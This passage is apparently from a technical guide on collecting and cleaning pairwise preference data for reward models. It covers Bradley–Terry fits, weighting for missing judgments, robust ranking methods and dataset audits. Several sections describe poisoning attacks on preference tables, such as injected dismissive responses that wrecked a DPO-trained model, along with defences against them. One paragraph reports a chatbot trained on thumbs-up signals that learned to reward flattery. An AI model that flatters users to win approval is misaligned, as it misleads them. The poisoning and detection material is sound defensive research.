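A Bradley–Terry fit doesn't need an answer for every pair. Its loss is a sum over the comparisons people made, so an unobserved pair adds nothing and the team doesn't have to invent a label for it. Suppose annotators compare chatbot K with L, and L with M, but never K with M. If K beats L and L beats M 73% of the time each, both score gaps are 1. The model therefore places K 2 points above M and predicts that K would win 88% of the time.

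Scores fitted to the comparisons can rank all the chatbots only if a chain of comparisons links every chatbot to every other. In graph terms, if each chatbot is a point and each compared pair is a line, the graph must be connected. Suppose people compare K only with L, and M only with N. Adding 10 to the scores of both M and N changes no prediction about the observed comparisons, so we can't tell from the data whether M is better than K.

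Even a connected graph may not give finite scores. If K and L win every comparison against M and N, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two groups' scores grows. The scores are finite only if, however the chatbots are divided into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other.

Indirect comparisons between chatbots can also be imprecise. If annotators compare K with L, L with M, and M with N, the estimated gap between K and N combines the errors of three separate gaps. If they use the same number of comparisons to compare K, M and N with L instead, any two chatbots are at most two steps apart.

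In most preference datasets, each response appears in only one pair, so the graph consists of thousands of separate pieces. A reward model can still learn from them because it computes scores from the text, and what it learns from one pair affects its scores for others. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, extend the idea of connectivity to this case. They consider every two reward models that training could produce and take the smallest value of

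(average squared difference between the two models' margins on the compared pairs) / (variance of the difference between their scores on the responses that matter)

If two models have the same margin on every compared pair but score the test responses differently, connectivity is 0, and the data can't be used to tell which model is right. The researchers' upper bound on the error in the learned margins is inversely proportional to connectivity.

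They also trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback, a general-purpose dataset.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The two datasets that emphasise safety have low connectivity to general prompts and low accuracy. However, PKU-SafeRLHF was slightly more accurate than HH-RLHF even though it had about a quarter of the connectivity, and four datasets are too few to establish a link between connectivity and accuracy. Low connectivity is best treated as a warning that the training pairs may not cover the intended use.

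### Inverse-probability weighting

When recorded facts explain why some pairs get answers more often than others, a team can correct the imbalance by weighting each answer by 1 divided by the probability that its pair would be answered. Suppose annotators compare a new model's response, A, with an old model's response, B, on 1,000 prompts. The choice is clear for 800 pairs and contested for 200, and annotators answer the clear pairs far more often.

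| | Clear | Contested | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Answered | 720 (90%) | 60 (30%) | 780 |
| Answers that prefer A | 576 (80%) | 18 (30%) | 594 (76%) |
| Weight of each answer | 1 / 0.9 = 1.11 | 1 / 0.3 = 3.33 | |
| Weighted answers that prefer A | 640 | 60 | 700 (70%) |

A wins 76% of the answered pairs. If the skipped pairs in each group resemble the answered ones, A's true win rate is 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 30% = 70%, which weighting recovers.

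Unequal weights reduce precision. The effective sample size is usually calculated as the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is 1,000² / 1,556, so the 780 answers give about as much precision as 643 equally weighted ones. The loss becomes severe when a group has very few answers. If annotators had answered only two contested pairs, each answer would stand for 100 pairs, and the estimate would be 64%, 74% or 84% depending on those two answers. Weighting cannot help when a group has no answers at all, as with the medical prompts that HelpSteer3's annotators were told to skip.

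Training can use the same weights. In *Learning Preference from Observed Rankings*, Chen, Fuh and Tsai (2026) multiply each comparison's term in a Bradley–Terry-style loss by 1 divided by the estimated probability of observing that comparison. They use sales data from an online wine shop and assume that this probability is the product of a separate probability for each wine. If a customer considers one wine with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.2, the comparison has a probability of 0.1 and a weight of 10. The assumption fails if the shop tends to recommend the two wines together. The method predicted purchases better than a popularity ranking did. However, it counts a wine the customer never bought as having lost to every wine they did buy, so it still turns some missing information into negative judgments.

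Weighting matters most when a reward model can't fit every kind of pair equally well. Pukdee and colleagues show that minimising the Bradley–Terry loss is equivalent to minimising the mismatch between true and predicted preferences, averaged over pairs in proportion to how often people compared them. A small reward model may therefore fit frequently answered pairs at the expense of rarely answered ones, and weighting counteracts this. If the model already predicts both correctly, weights mostly add noise.

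### When the preference affects the answer

Now suppose that the contested pairs involve crude jokes, and that people who prefer A are too embarrassed to say so. Annotators actually prefer A in 120 of the 200 pairs but answer only 15% of those, giving 18 votes for A. They answer 52.5% of the other 80, giving 42 votes for B. The team sees the same 780 answers, and weighting again gives 70%. But the true figure is now (640 + 120) / 1,000 = 76%, so the raw figure happens to be right and weighting makes the estimate worse. The team cannot determine which of the two scenarios is true by analyzing those answers alone.

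The team can still calculate how high or low the true figure could be:

| Assumption | Lowest share for A | Highest share for A |
|---|---|---|
| None: all 220 unanswered pairs could go either way | 59.4% | 81.4% |
| The skipped clear pairs resemble the answered ones | 65.8% | 79.8% |
| In addition, on contested pairs, people who prefer A are between half and twice as likely to answer as people who prefer B | 67.5% | 73.2% |

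Even without any assumptions, A wins more than half of all pairs, which may be all the team needs to know. For the contested pairs alone, the range without assumptions is 9% to 79%, so the team can't say which response people prefer there. The limit in the last row rules out the embarrassment story, in which people who prefer A are much less than half as likely to answer as others, so the team would need a reason to believe that limit.

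A follow-up sample can narrow the range. The team draws 50 of the 140 skipped contested pairs at random and tries hard to get answers, for instance by offering higher pay or more privacy. A should win about 15 of the 50 if skipping had nothing to do with preference, and about 36 if the embarrassment explanation is right. If 10 of the 50 pairs still go unanswered, they represent about 28 of the original 1,000, so the range shrinks from 14 points to about 3, plus sampling error. The follow-up should go to the same annotators where possible, because new people can report only their own preferences.

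### Thumbs-up and thumbs-down

Ordinary users leave far more responses unrated than hired annotators do. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, analysed nine weeks of logs from 372 Google developers who used an AI coding assistant. The developers gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6%.

The researchers used a language model to detect praise or frustration in the developers' next messages, which gave a signal on about 8% of turns. In a checked sample, its labels matched those of human readers 75% of the time. This signal is selective too, with about seven negative messages for every positive one, perhaps because developers have to correct a bad response but don't have to reply to a good one. Developers whose early messages were more negative were also slightly less likely to keep using the assistant (a correlation of 0.15), so later feedback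 may leave out some of the least satisfied people.

Estimating how satisfied users are from counts of thumbs-up and thumbs-down requires an assumption about which users give ratings. Suppose 10,000 responses receive 100 thumbs-up and 200 thumbs-down. These counts would result if 80% of the responses satisfied their users, and 1.25% of satisfied users and 10% of dissatisfied users gave a rating. They would also result if only a third of the responses satisfied their users and 3% of both groups gave a rating.

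Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, measured the resulting error in a simulation. They counted a response from UltraFeedback as good if GPT-4 had scored it at least 7 out of 10, which made 62.5% of the responses good. They grouped the prompts by topic and simulated users who give feedback more often on some topics than others and, in most runs, more often when dissatisfied. The table shows how many percentage points each estimate was from the true value.

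| How much more likely dissatisfied users are to respond | Raw feedback | Weighted by topic | With assumed response rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 2.5 | 0.2 | 12.5 |
| Up to 3 times | 18.0 | 11.8 | 4.4 |
| Up to 10 times | 36.3 | 24.6 | 7.7 |
| Up to 30 times | 43.0 | 31.2 | 12.9 |

Weighting by topic is almost perfect when only the topic affects who responds, but it fails badly when dissatisfaction also affects who responds. The last column comes from a statistical model that starts from the rough assumption that 7% of satisfied users respond and that dissatisfied users are 2.5 times as likely to. This model does much better than topic weighting when there is strong bias and worse when there is none. At the third setting, its 95% interval contained the true value in all 50 repeat simulations, but the intervals were typically about 40 points wide.

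A feedback dashboard records only how many ratings arrived, and as the example with 300 ratings shows, the same count can result from very different response rates. A company therefore can't read these response rates off its dashboard, although Morandi and Viswanathan argue that it can. The assumed rates also suit the simulation, which drew the response rates of satisfied users from between 2% and 12%. To use the method on real feedback, a company should first estimate its response rates by asking a random sample of users for a rating.

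Some companies also collect signals such as copying a response, which can show approval but not disapproval. In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) assume that users copy a response only if they like it and are inclined to act. Suppose users like 60% of responses and would act on 30%, independently. They would copy 18% and like 0.6 × 0.7 / 0.82 = 51% of the rest, so treating every uncopied response as disliked would be wrong about half the time.

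ImplicitRM trains one model to predict whether the user likes a response and another to predict whether they would act. It then counts each uncopied response as partly liked and partly disliked. On three preference datasets with simulated copying, it predicted true preferences better than a method that treats uncopied responses as disliked. The share of variance explained rose from 12% to 31% on HelpSteer, from 15% to 52% on UltraFeedback, and from 55% to 79% on PKU-SafeRLHF.

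The proof that ImplicitRM is unbiased assumes that it correctly estimates both the probability that a user likes a response and the probability that they act on a response they like. Data on copying alone may not be enough to estimate both. For example, users would copy 18% of responses if they liked 30% and copied 60% of those, or if they liked 60% and copied 30% of those. A random sample of explicit ratings would help to separate the two probabilities.

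*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes the improvement of chatbots in a live product, reports two problems with training on such signals. Users often gave no thumbs-up when a chatbot asked a clarifying question but gave one after the final answer, so a model trained on this feedback favoured long answers over questions. They also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, so the model learned to reward flattery. The developers stopped using these signals as a direct training target and kept them only as additional scores for choosing among candidate responses.

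### Collection as a missing-data problem

A team that chooses which judgments to buy also chooses which will be missing, and it can make those gaps easy to correct. Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, rank chatbots from incomplete comparisons, which can include ties. They assume that judgments are missing at random and that every pair has some chance of selection. For a simple win rate, their estimator averages the following over all pairs:

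p + (R / π) × (Y − p)

Here p is a model's predicted probability that A wins, π is the probability of getting a judgment, and Y is 1 if the annotator prefers A and 0 otherwise. The first term gives a prediction for every pair, and the second corrects these predictions with the human judgments.

Suppose an LLM judge predicts that A wins 90% of the 800 clear pairs and 60% of the 200 contested ones. Using those predictions for every pair gives A a win rate of 84%. On the pairs that humans judged, the predictions are 10 points too high for clear pairs and 30 points too high for contested ones. Subtracting 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 30 = 14 points returns the estimate to 70%. If the team knows π, the corrected estimate is right on average however poor the judge is, but a better judge makes it more precise.

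Filling in missing judgments with predictions can make a ranking look far more certain than it is. In simulations, 95% confidence intervals based on these predictions alone contained the true scores in only 5% to 20% of runs, while the corrected intervals contained them in 85% to 97%. On real data from Chatbot Arena, the two methods gave similar scores, but the uncorrected intervals had almost no width.

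Frauen and colleagues also derive a rule for spending a labelling budget. The probability of buying a judgment should be proportional to

√(variance of the preference × (influence on the ranking)² / cost)

In the example with 1,000 pairs, the variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for clear pairs and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for contested ones. If both kinds cost the same and have equal influence, the team should sample contested pairs about 15% more often than clear ones. If contested pairs need an expert who costs four times as much, the team should sample them a little over half as often as clear ones. In simulations, the rule reduced error by 4% to 15% compared with random collection, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped heavily. Random collection is simpler and seems to be nearly as accurate.

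In *Labels or Preferences?*, Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026) study how to divide a budget between expensive true labels and cheap comparisons. Two AI models each guess a quantity, such as how polite a message is, and a person can either measure it or say only which guess is closer. The true label also shows which guess is closer, so each item has both judgments, only the comparison, or neither. The method estimates how much each kind of judgment would reduce the uncertainty of the final result, then chooses the mix that reduces it most within the budget.

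In the simplest version, it is worth buying some comparisons if

cost of a true label / cost of a comparison > information gained from a true label / information gained from a comparison

If a true label gives five times as much information as a comparison, the team should buy comparisons when a true label costs more than five times as much. It still needs some true labels, because the uncertainty grows without limit as their share approaches zero.

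On 5,512 online requests with human politeness scores, the method gave narrower confidence intervals than spending the whole budget on true labels, and coverage stayed close to the intended 90%. However, Dong and colleagues computed the comparisons from the human scores instead of asking annotators for them, and their theory assumes that comparisons contain no errors. A team choosing between quick crowd judgments and careful expert ones could use the same reasoning, but it would first need to measure how often the crowd is wrong.

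### Choosing what to do about a gap

For a win rate or a ranking, the team should start by calculating the range of possible results, as in the table of bounds. For reward-model training, it should compare answer rates across subjects, languages and types of annotator. It can then go through the options in order of cost:

1. Leave the gap if the decision is the same at both ends of the range, or if answer rates barely differ between groups and nothing suggests that preferences affect who answers. The risk is that a small subject disappears inside a reassuring average, so the team should check sensitive subjects separately.
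2. Reweight if recorded facts explain the differences in answer rates and every important group has at least several dozen answers. The risks are that a few heavily weighted answers dominate the result, and that an unseen preference affects who answers, in which case weighting can make the error larger.
3. Collect more if a group has no answers, the comparison graph is disconnected, or people may be hiding or withholding one kind of preference. A random sample of the gaps is better than whichever answers are easiest to get. The main risks are the expense and the possibility that the people who finally answer differ from those who still refuse.
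4. Let a model fill in the rest only if a random sample of human answers is available to correct it. The risk is that the model's biases spread through the dataset while the extra labels make the result look more precise.

The next section covers a special case of the last option, completing a whole table of comparisons at once. The correction used by Frauen and colleagues applies to win rates and rankings but doesn't repair individual labels, so a reward model trained on filled-in labels will learn the judge's mistakes. The provenance record should mark every filled-in label so that the team can train with and without those labels and compare the results on pairs that people judged.

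## Recovering a ranking from incomplete and corrupted comparisons

When annotators compare the same responses many times, the results constrain one another. If K usually beats L and L usually beats M, then K should usually beat M. CURATRON, the method that Nguyen and colleagues tried on the Hawaii travel posts, uses these constraints to fill in missing comparisons and find false ones.

### The log-odds table

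The method starts with a table that has one row and one column for each response to a prompt. Each cell holds a win rate P, the share of judgments in which the row's response beat the column's. CURATRON then replaces each win rate with its log-odds:

log-odds = log(P / (1 − P))

Under the Bradley–Terry model, if response i beats response j with probability P, the log-odds ln(P / (1 − P)) equal the difference between their scores, r(i) − r(j). A win rate of 50% therefore corresponds to a difference of 0, 95% to about 3, and anything below 50% to a negative difference.

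Suppose responses A, B, C and D have scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| C | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| D | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

Every column is the list of scores (3, 2, 1, 0) minus a constant, so we can build the whole table from two lists, the scores and a list of ones to multiply by the constant. The number of lists needed is the table's rank. This table has rank two, and so would a table for 400 responses with different scores. A table for 15 responses has 105 separate win rates but only 14 independent score differences, so much of the table is redundant and can be used to fill gaps and find errors.

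The idea comes from Rajkumar and Agarwal's *When can we rank well...?* (2016). They show that several other models of choice also give low-rank tables after a suitable transformation, and that roughly n log n randomly chosen comparisons are enough to learn a good ranking of n items.

### One flipped comparison among four responses

Now suppose someone reverses the result between A and D, so that the table has −3 where it should have 3. Adding up the log-odds along any indirect path from A to D still gives the right answer:

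| Path | Sum of log-odds |
|---|---|
| A to B to D | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| A to C to D | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| A to B to C to D | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |
| A to C to B to D | 2 − 1 + 2 = 3 |
| A to D directly | −3 |

All four indirect paths between A and D contradict the direct comparison, which is true of no other pair. For A and B, for example, the direct log-odds is 1, and the path through C also gives 2 − 1 = 1. Only paths that use the A–D entry disagree. The simplest explanation is therefore that this entry is wrong. If it were missing instead, the same four paths would give its value as 3.

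Identifying a false comparison takes at least four responses. With three, each pair has only one indirect path, so a single false entry makes all three comparisons conflict, and it is impossible to tell from the table which one is false.

Two false entries can make the method fail. Suppose an attacker changes D's results against A and B to match a score of 4 for D, but leaves D's loss to C unchanged. Scores of 3, 2, 1 and 4 for A, B, C and D now fit five of the six comparisons, while the true scores fit only four. A search for the fewest false entries would therefore label the honest comparison between C and D as the corrupt one.

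### The CURATRON algorithm

The algorithm has four steps:

1. Estimate the win rate for each compared pair by dividing wins by judgments, and convert it to log-odds.
2. Fill in the missing entries with OptSpace, a matrix completion algorithm.
3. Split the completed table into a rank-two part and a sparse part, using robust principal component analysis (robust PCA).
4. Convert the rank-two part back to win rates and rank the responses.

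Matrix completion estimates the missing entries of a table from the known ones, assuming the full table has low rank. *Matrix Completion from Noisy Entries* (Keshavan, Montanari and Oh, 2009) describes an algorithm for this called OptSpace. It first fills the empty cells with zeros and sets to zero any row or column with more than twice the average number of known entries. It then finds the closest table of the required rank and adjusts it step by step to fit the known entries better. The analysis assumes that entries are missing uniformly at random, so it doesn't cover annotators who avoid particular comparisons.

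Principal component analysis (PCA) fits a low-rank table by minimising squared errors, so a few extreme entries can distort the fit. Robust PCA instead treats the data as the sum of a low-rank table and a sparse one, in which most entries are zero and the rest may be of any size. CURATRON uses the algorithm from *Non-convex Robust PCA* (Netrapalli, Niranjan and colleagues, 2014). It sets aside the largest entries and fits a rank-one table to the rest. It then repeatedly sets aside the entries that differ most from the current fit and refits, lowering the threshold for setting entries aside each time. Next, it repeats these steps with rank two. The entries still set aside at the end are the suspected corruption.

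Nguyen and colleagues rank the responses with the Copeland method, which counts how many other responses each one beats more than half the time. When no comparisons are missing, the algorithm can skip step 2, and they call this version RORATRON.

Each suspect entry combines everyone's votes on a pair, so it shows which pair to investigate but not who is responsible. Using these entries to identify malicious annotators, as has been suggested, also requires the individual votes in the provenance record.

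The order of steps 2 and 3 is a weakness because OptSpace fills the gaps while the false entries are still in the table. In the four-response example, suppose A–D is reversed and B–D is missing. The path from B to D through C gives 2, but the path through A gives −4. OptSpace's estimate is a compromise between them, so robust PCA may receive two wrong entries instead of one.

### Simulations with 15 responses

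Nguyen and colleagues took six responses to the Hawaii prompt from a public collection and nine from other models. GPT-4 Turbo scored all 15 between 0 and 1, and the researchers used the Bradley–Terry formula to convert the scores into win rates. They then deleted and corrupted entries at random, ran the algorithm, and averaged the results over five runs.

Nguyen and colleagues measured the error as the square root of the summed squared errors in all cells, divided by the square root of the summed squares of the original win rates. The table compares the June 2024 workshop version of their paper with a longer revision, in which they changed the corruption and added dummy responses.

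| Test | Workshop version | Revision | Revision with 15 dummy responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons needed for zero error, none corrupted | 50–55% | about 60% | about 30% |
| Corrupted entries, none missing | 35%, error about 6% | 10%, error 0% | 40%, error 0% |
| Both missing and corrupted entries | 15% of each, error about 4% | 10% of each, error about 1% | 20% of each, error about 2% |

The workshop version corrupted a win rate by adding a random number between −5 and 5. Taken literally, this gives an impossible win rate, below 0 or above 1, about nine times out of ten. The revision drew the corrupting values between 0.269 and 0.731, the range that win rates can take when scores lie between 0 and 1. Smaller changes are harder to detect, which may be why the revision reports success only at lower corruption rates unless it adds dummies.

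The dummies are imaginary bad responses that lose to every real response 73.1% of the time and tie with one another. They give no information about which real response is better, but they add 330 clean comparisons to the original 105. If 42 of the original 105 comparisons (40%) are corrupt, adding the dummies lowers the corrupt share to 42 of 435, or just under 10%. The dummy columns also help robust PCA by supplying clean copies of the list of ones used to build the log-odds table.

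The results for missing data are less impressive than they look, because the simulated win rates follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Any 14 comparisons that link all 15 responses determine every score difference, so an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit could recover the full table from just those 13% of the comparisons. When half of the comparisons are deleted at random, the rest still link all 15 responses more than 99% of the time. CURATRON's advantage, if it has one, must therefore come from handling corruption.

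The error measure also makes the results look better than they are. GPT-4 Turbo's scores ran from 0.20 to 0.95, so even the best response beat the worst only 68% of the time. A table with 50% in every cell, which gives no ranking, would therefore have an error of only about 15%. An error of 6% means a cell is typically off by 3 percentage points. Most responses beat the next one down by only 51.2% to 48.8%, so neighbours in the ranking could easily change places.

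Finally, the simulated win rates contain no sampling error, as if an unlimited number of annotators had judged every pair. In a real project, a win rate near 50% based on K judgments has log-odds with a standard error of about 2/√K. With 10 judgments per pair, that is 0.63, almost as large as the gap between the best and worst responses. To reduce the standard error of a score difference to 0.05, the gap between most neighbouring responses, even a method that pools all 105 comparisons perfectly would need about 210 judgments per pair, or about 22,000 for this one prompt. With a single judgment per pair, every win rate is 0% or 100%, so its log-odds is infinite.

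### Tests against other methods and in training

The revision also compares RORATRON with three standard ranking methods on simulated tables of 500 responses: the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit, the Borda count and Rank Centrality. Rank Centrality uses a random walk that moves between responses, usually towards the winner, and ranks them by how much time the walk spends at each. The simulated attacker shifted the log-odds of randomly chosen pairs by 5 to 10, enough to turn an even contest into a win rate of over 99%. RORATRON had the lowest error throughout, which is good evidence that robust PCA handles large, scattered errors better than methods that use every entry as given.

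To test the effect on training, Nguyen and colleagues collected up to 34 responses to each of 80 prompts and used GPT-4's ratings in place of human votes. They added five dismissive responses to each prompt, such as one telling users to find the information themselves. The attacker gave these responses high win rates against 45% of the others and lowered some of the best responses' win rates. All 80 win-rate tables then had a rank well above two, a sign of tampering. They cleaned the tables with RORATRON and dummy responses, then used DPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on each version of the data.

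| Training data | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2 | Average length of responses |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.20% | 1,725 |
| Corrupted | 0.00% | 170 |
| Cleaned | 10.84% | 1,718 |

The attack ruined the model, and cleaning the data prevented the damage. Oddly, the cleaned data gave a better model than the original data did. The gap is nearly four standard errors, but those errors cover only the choice of test questions, so the gap may reflect differences between training runs or in how the researchers sampled pairs. They also did not train a model on tables cleaned in a simpler way, such as with an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit or a filter for short dismissive replies, which might have worked just as well.

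### What the guarantees allow

Nguyen and colleagues prove that their algorithms recover a good ranking under certain conditions. For RORATRON, the number of corrupted entries in any row, d, must satisfy

d < n / (512 μ² r)

Here n is the number of responses, r is the rank, and μ is the coherence, which measures how unevenly the table's structure is spread over its rows. μ is at least 1. It is large if one response is terrible and the rest are equally good, because all the structure then lies in one row and one column, where it looks like corruption.

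With 15 responses, a rank of two and a coherence of 1, the limit is 15 / 1,024, or about 0.015 corrupted entries per row. The guarantee therefore covers only tables with no corruption. The limit allows one corrupted entry per row only when there are more than 1,024 responses.

The paper's own formula for coherence makes the limit stricter still. It puts μ at √(n/2) or more, so μ² is at least n/2 and

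n / (512 μ² r) ≤ n / (1,024 × n/2) = 1/512

The limit is then below one for any number of responses, although the revision's abstract says the method tolerates a number of corrupted comparisons per response that grows in proportion to n. The formula seems too pessimistic. Calculating the coherence directly from GPT-4 Turbo's 15 scores gives a μ² of about 2.1, and a long list of evenly spaced scores gives about 2. The limit is then n / 2,048, which grows with n, but very slowly.

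By contrast, corrupting 35% of the entries in the simulation puts about five false entries in each row. The algorithm can evidently tolerate far more corruption than its guarantee covers, at least when the corruption is random. For a table of realistic size, the evidence for using it comes from simulations.

The guarantee also requires many judgments of every pair. If a team accepts that 5% of the pairs may end up in the wrong order, the least demanding version of the theorem in the revision requires about 40 trillion judgments per pair with GPT-4 Turbo's scores. The method may need far fewer in practice, since worst-case theorems often have very loose constants, but no realistic project could rely on the theorem.

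When comparisons are missing as well, the required number is n⁴ divided by the smallest score gap, times an unspecified constant. For the 15 responses, 15⁴ / 0.05 is about a million before multiplying by the constant. The theorem also requires that no win rate change by more than the smallest gap times log(n)/n, divided by another unspecified constant. If that constant is at least 1, the theorem covers only changes of up to 0.9 percentage points, which are too small to reverse even the closest pairs, whose win rate is 51.2%.

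### Coordinated corruption

Random errors are easier to find because they tend to be inconsistent with one another, whereas a careful attacker would make the false entries consistent. In *Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Comparisons in the Presence of Adversarial Corruptions*, Agarwal, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) worked out how much corruption any method could tolerate if all the honest win rates were exact. Recovery is possible only if, for every way of dividing the items into two groups, the honest comparisons between the groups outnumber the corrupted ones. The attack on D in the four-response example violates this condition, because two of the three comparisons that link D to the other responses are false.

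By the same rule, an attacker can move one of 15 responses anywhere in the ranking by consistently changing 8 of its 14 comparisons. Those 8 are less than 8% of the 105 pairs, yet CURATRON made no errors at a corruption rate of 10% when the false entries were random, so the overall rate is again a poor measure of the danger. If the attacker can corrupt only a limited number of comparisons for each response, that limit must be at most 3 of 14 to guarantee that the true scores are identifiable. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the threshold for large, randomly chosen sets of comparisons is a quarter of each item's comparisons.

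Their own algorithm looks for inconsistent loops of comparisons. The log-odds along a loop from A to B to C and back to A should add up to zero, apart from sampling error. If they don't, at least one comparison in the loop is corrupt. The algorithm gives each comparison a suspicion score, chosen so that the scores in every inconsistent short loop add up to at least 1 while the overall total is as small as possible. It then removes the most suspicious comparisons and ranks the items using the rest.

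The proof covers corruption of at most 0.8% of each item's comparisons, but the algorithm did much better in tests. Agarwal and colleagues took real preferences among 16 items in one dataset and 12 in another, kept about 30% of the pairs, and added coordinated false comparisons. Their estimates stayed close to those from clean data, while two ordinary methods made large errors even at low corruption rates. Coordinated corruption is a harder test than CURATRON's random corruption, but the revised CURATRON paper doesn't compare against the loop method, so it's unclear which is better.

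The test also required well-connected data. Agarwal and colleagues rejected two other real datasets because corrupting a single comparison could have made the true scores impossible to identify. A team can reduce this risk by choosing pairs so that many comparisons link every group of responses to the rest.

### Removing annotators instead of entries

CURATRON and the loop method both assume that most entries in the table are clean. *Byzantine Spectral Ranking* (Datar, Rajkumar and Augustine, 2022) argues that this is unlikely in practice, because malicious annotators can vote on every pair. For example, suppose response A would beat each of 14 others 60% of the time, but a fifth of annotators always vote against it. A's win rate falls to 0.8 × 60% = 48% in all 14 comparisons. These false entries are consistent with one another, so the table looks like one produced by honest annotators in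 which A has a lower score.

Datar and colleagues therefore remove suspicious voters before ranking. A group of voters compares each response with all the responses it is paired with. For every possible way of counting those votes for or against the response, the algorithm looks for voters whose totals are far from the median. If too many voters stand out in the same way, it drops their votes on that response. It then ranks the responses with Rank Centrality, which on its own can fail badly when even a small fixed share of voters is malicious.

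In theory, this works as long as honest voters are in the majority, even if the malicious ones know the true scores, the algorithm and everyone else's votes. Datar and colleagues also prove that no method can succeed for every set of scores if at least half the voters are malicious. The earlier *Adversarial Top-K Ranking* (2016) also divides annotators into faithful and adversarial groups, but according to Datar and colleagues, this line of work assumes that adversaries vote the opposite way from honest voters.

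If a fifth of the voters are malicious and each response faces 14 others, the theorem requires at least 700 judgments of every pair. The basic algorithm must also check 2¹⁴ = 16,384 ways of counting the votes for each response, though a faster version splits the comparisons into smaller groups. Each voter must judge a response against all its rivals, but many projects limit how much one person can judge.

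A voter can also stand out because of unusual tastes. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this problem in CURATRON, which assumes that everyone shares one underlying ranking and may treat a minority's preferences as corruption. They recommend reviewing the entries it removes. Genuine cycles, in which people prefer K to L, L to M and M to K, don't fit the Bradley–Terry model either. *Model-free Rank Aggregation in the Presence of Rater Heterogeneity* (2025) addresses ranking without such a model when raters differ.

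### Which projects can use these methods

These methods best suit a fixed set of items that people compare many times, such as 20 chatbots on a public leaderboard. Each cell in the table of win rates then has enough votes for meaningful log-odds, and an operator can investigate any entry that conflicts with the rest. If only a few votes are suspect, the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit may be enough, since *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) shows that it stays accurate with a small number of arbitrarily corrupted comparisons.

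A team could also collect a table for each prompt, but judging half of the 105 pairs among 15 responses 10 times each takes about 530 judgments. The budget of 9,000 judgments discussed earlier would therefore cover only 17 prompts. Nguyen and colleagues used GPT-4's ratings because they knew of no public dataset in which several annotators compare many responses to each prompt.

A typical preference dataset has two responses per prompt and one judgment of each pair. Each prompt therefore has a single comparison, with no indirect comparisons to check it against. The Bradley–Terry model fits that comparison perfectly whichever response is labeled as preferred, so these methods cannot detect a flipped label. Pooling the prompts to compare chatbots would show which chatbot people prefer overall, but not which individual labels are wrong, because a weaker chatbot sometimes gives the better response.

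## Cleaning a finished dataset: removing, flipping and relabelling pairs

Even when each pair has only one label, a team can look for mechanical errors in the files, compare each label with a model's prediction, or pay people to judge some pairs again. It then has to decide whether to remove a suspect pair, flip its label, relabel it or keep it unchanged.

### Checks that need no statistics

Simple checks should come first, because a single software fault can spoil thousands of labels.

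| Fault | How to find it |
|---|---|
| Duplicate pairs | Search for records with the same prompt and the same two responses, in either order |
| Swapped columns | Read 20 pairs from each source by hand |
| Mismatched conversations | Check that both responses follow the same prompt |
| Identical responses | Compare the two columns |
| Broken scores | Sort by score and read the records at both ends |
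| Overlap with test sets | Search the training data for every test prompt |

Accidental copies give a pair extra weight in training, but separate judgments of one pair by different annotators are useful. The provenance record distinguishes the two. Reading 20 pairs is enough to notice swapped columns. If labels are normally right 80% of the time, a careful reader will agree with about 16 of the 20 in a sound file and about 4 in a reversed one. Reversals are easy to cause. For example, HelpSteer3 uses negative scores when Response 1 is better, so a program that assumed the opposite would reverse every label.

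Even well-known datasets contain pairs whose two responses follow different conversations. Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) report in *First-Order In-Context Shapley* that their training software rejected 310 such pairs out of the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of crowd workers' judgments about helpfulness and harmlessness.

Sorting by score exposed a serious fault in UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 63,000 prompts with several responses to each. GPT-4 had rated every response for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following, and had also written a critique with an overall score. The developers of the chatbot Zephyr used the overall score to pick the chosen response for each prompt. In late 2023 the data-annotation company Argilla sorted the chosen responses by score, started reading from the highest, and found some with the top score of 10 and a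 highly negative critique. Argilla narrowed the problem down to about 2,000 examples and reported it to the dataset's developers.

While working on a fix, Argilla replaced the overall score with the average of the four ratings. According to Argilla's *Introducing Notus*, this changed the chosen response for about 30,000 of the 63,000 prompts. The broken scores can explain only a small part of these changes. In most cases, the response with GPT-4's highest overall score was not the one with its highest average rating, so nearly half of the labels depended on which of the two measures a developer used.

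Argilla then trained a model, Notus, with Zephyr's recipe and the new labels. Notus had a win rate of 91.4% on the AlpacaEval benchmark, compared with 90.6% for Zephyr, and scored 7.30 on another benchmark, MT-Bench, compared with 7.34. The scores hardly changed even though nearly half of the chosen responses were different, so a respectable benchmark score is weak evidence that the labels are sound.

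UltraFeedback also contained prompts from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Argilla learned of this only after training Notus, and warned that both models' scores on that test were probably inaccurate.

### How automatic detectors work

Once the files are sound, a team can compare each label with another estimate of which response is better. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) tested 13 methods that either make this comparison or filter out poor prompts.

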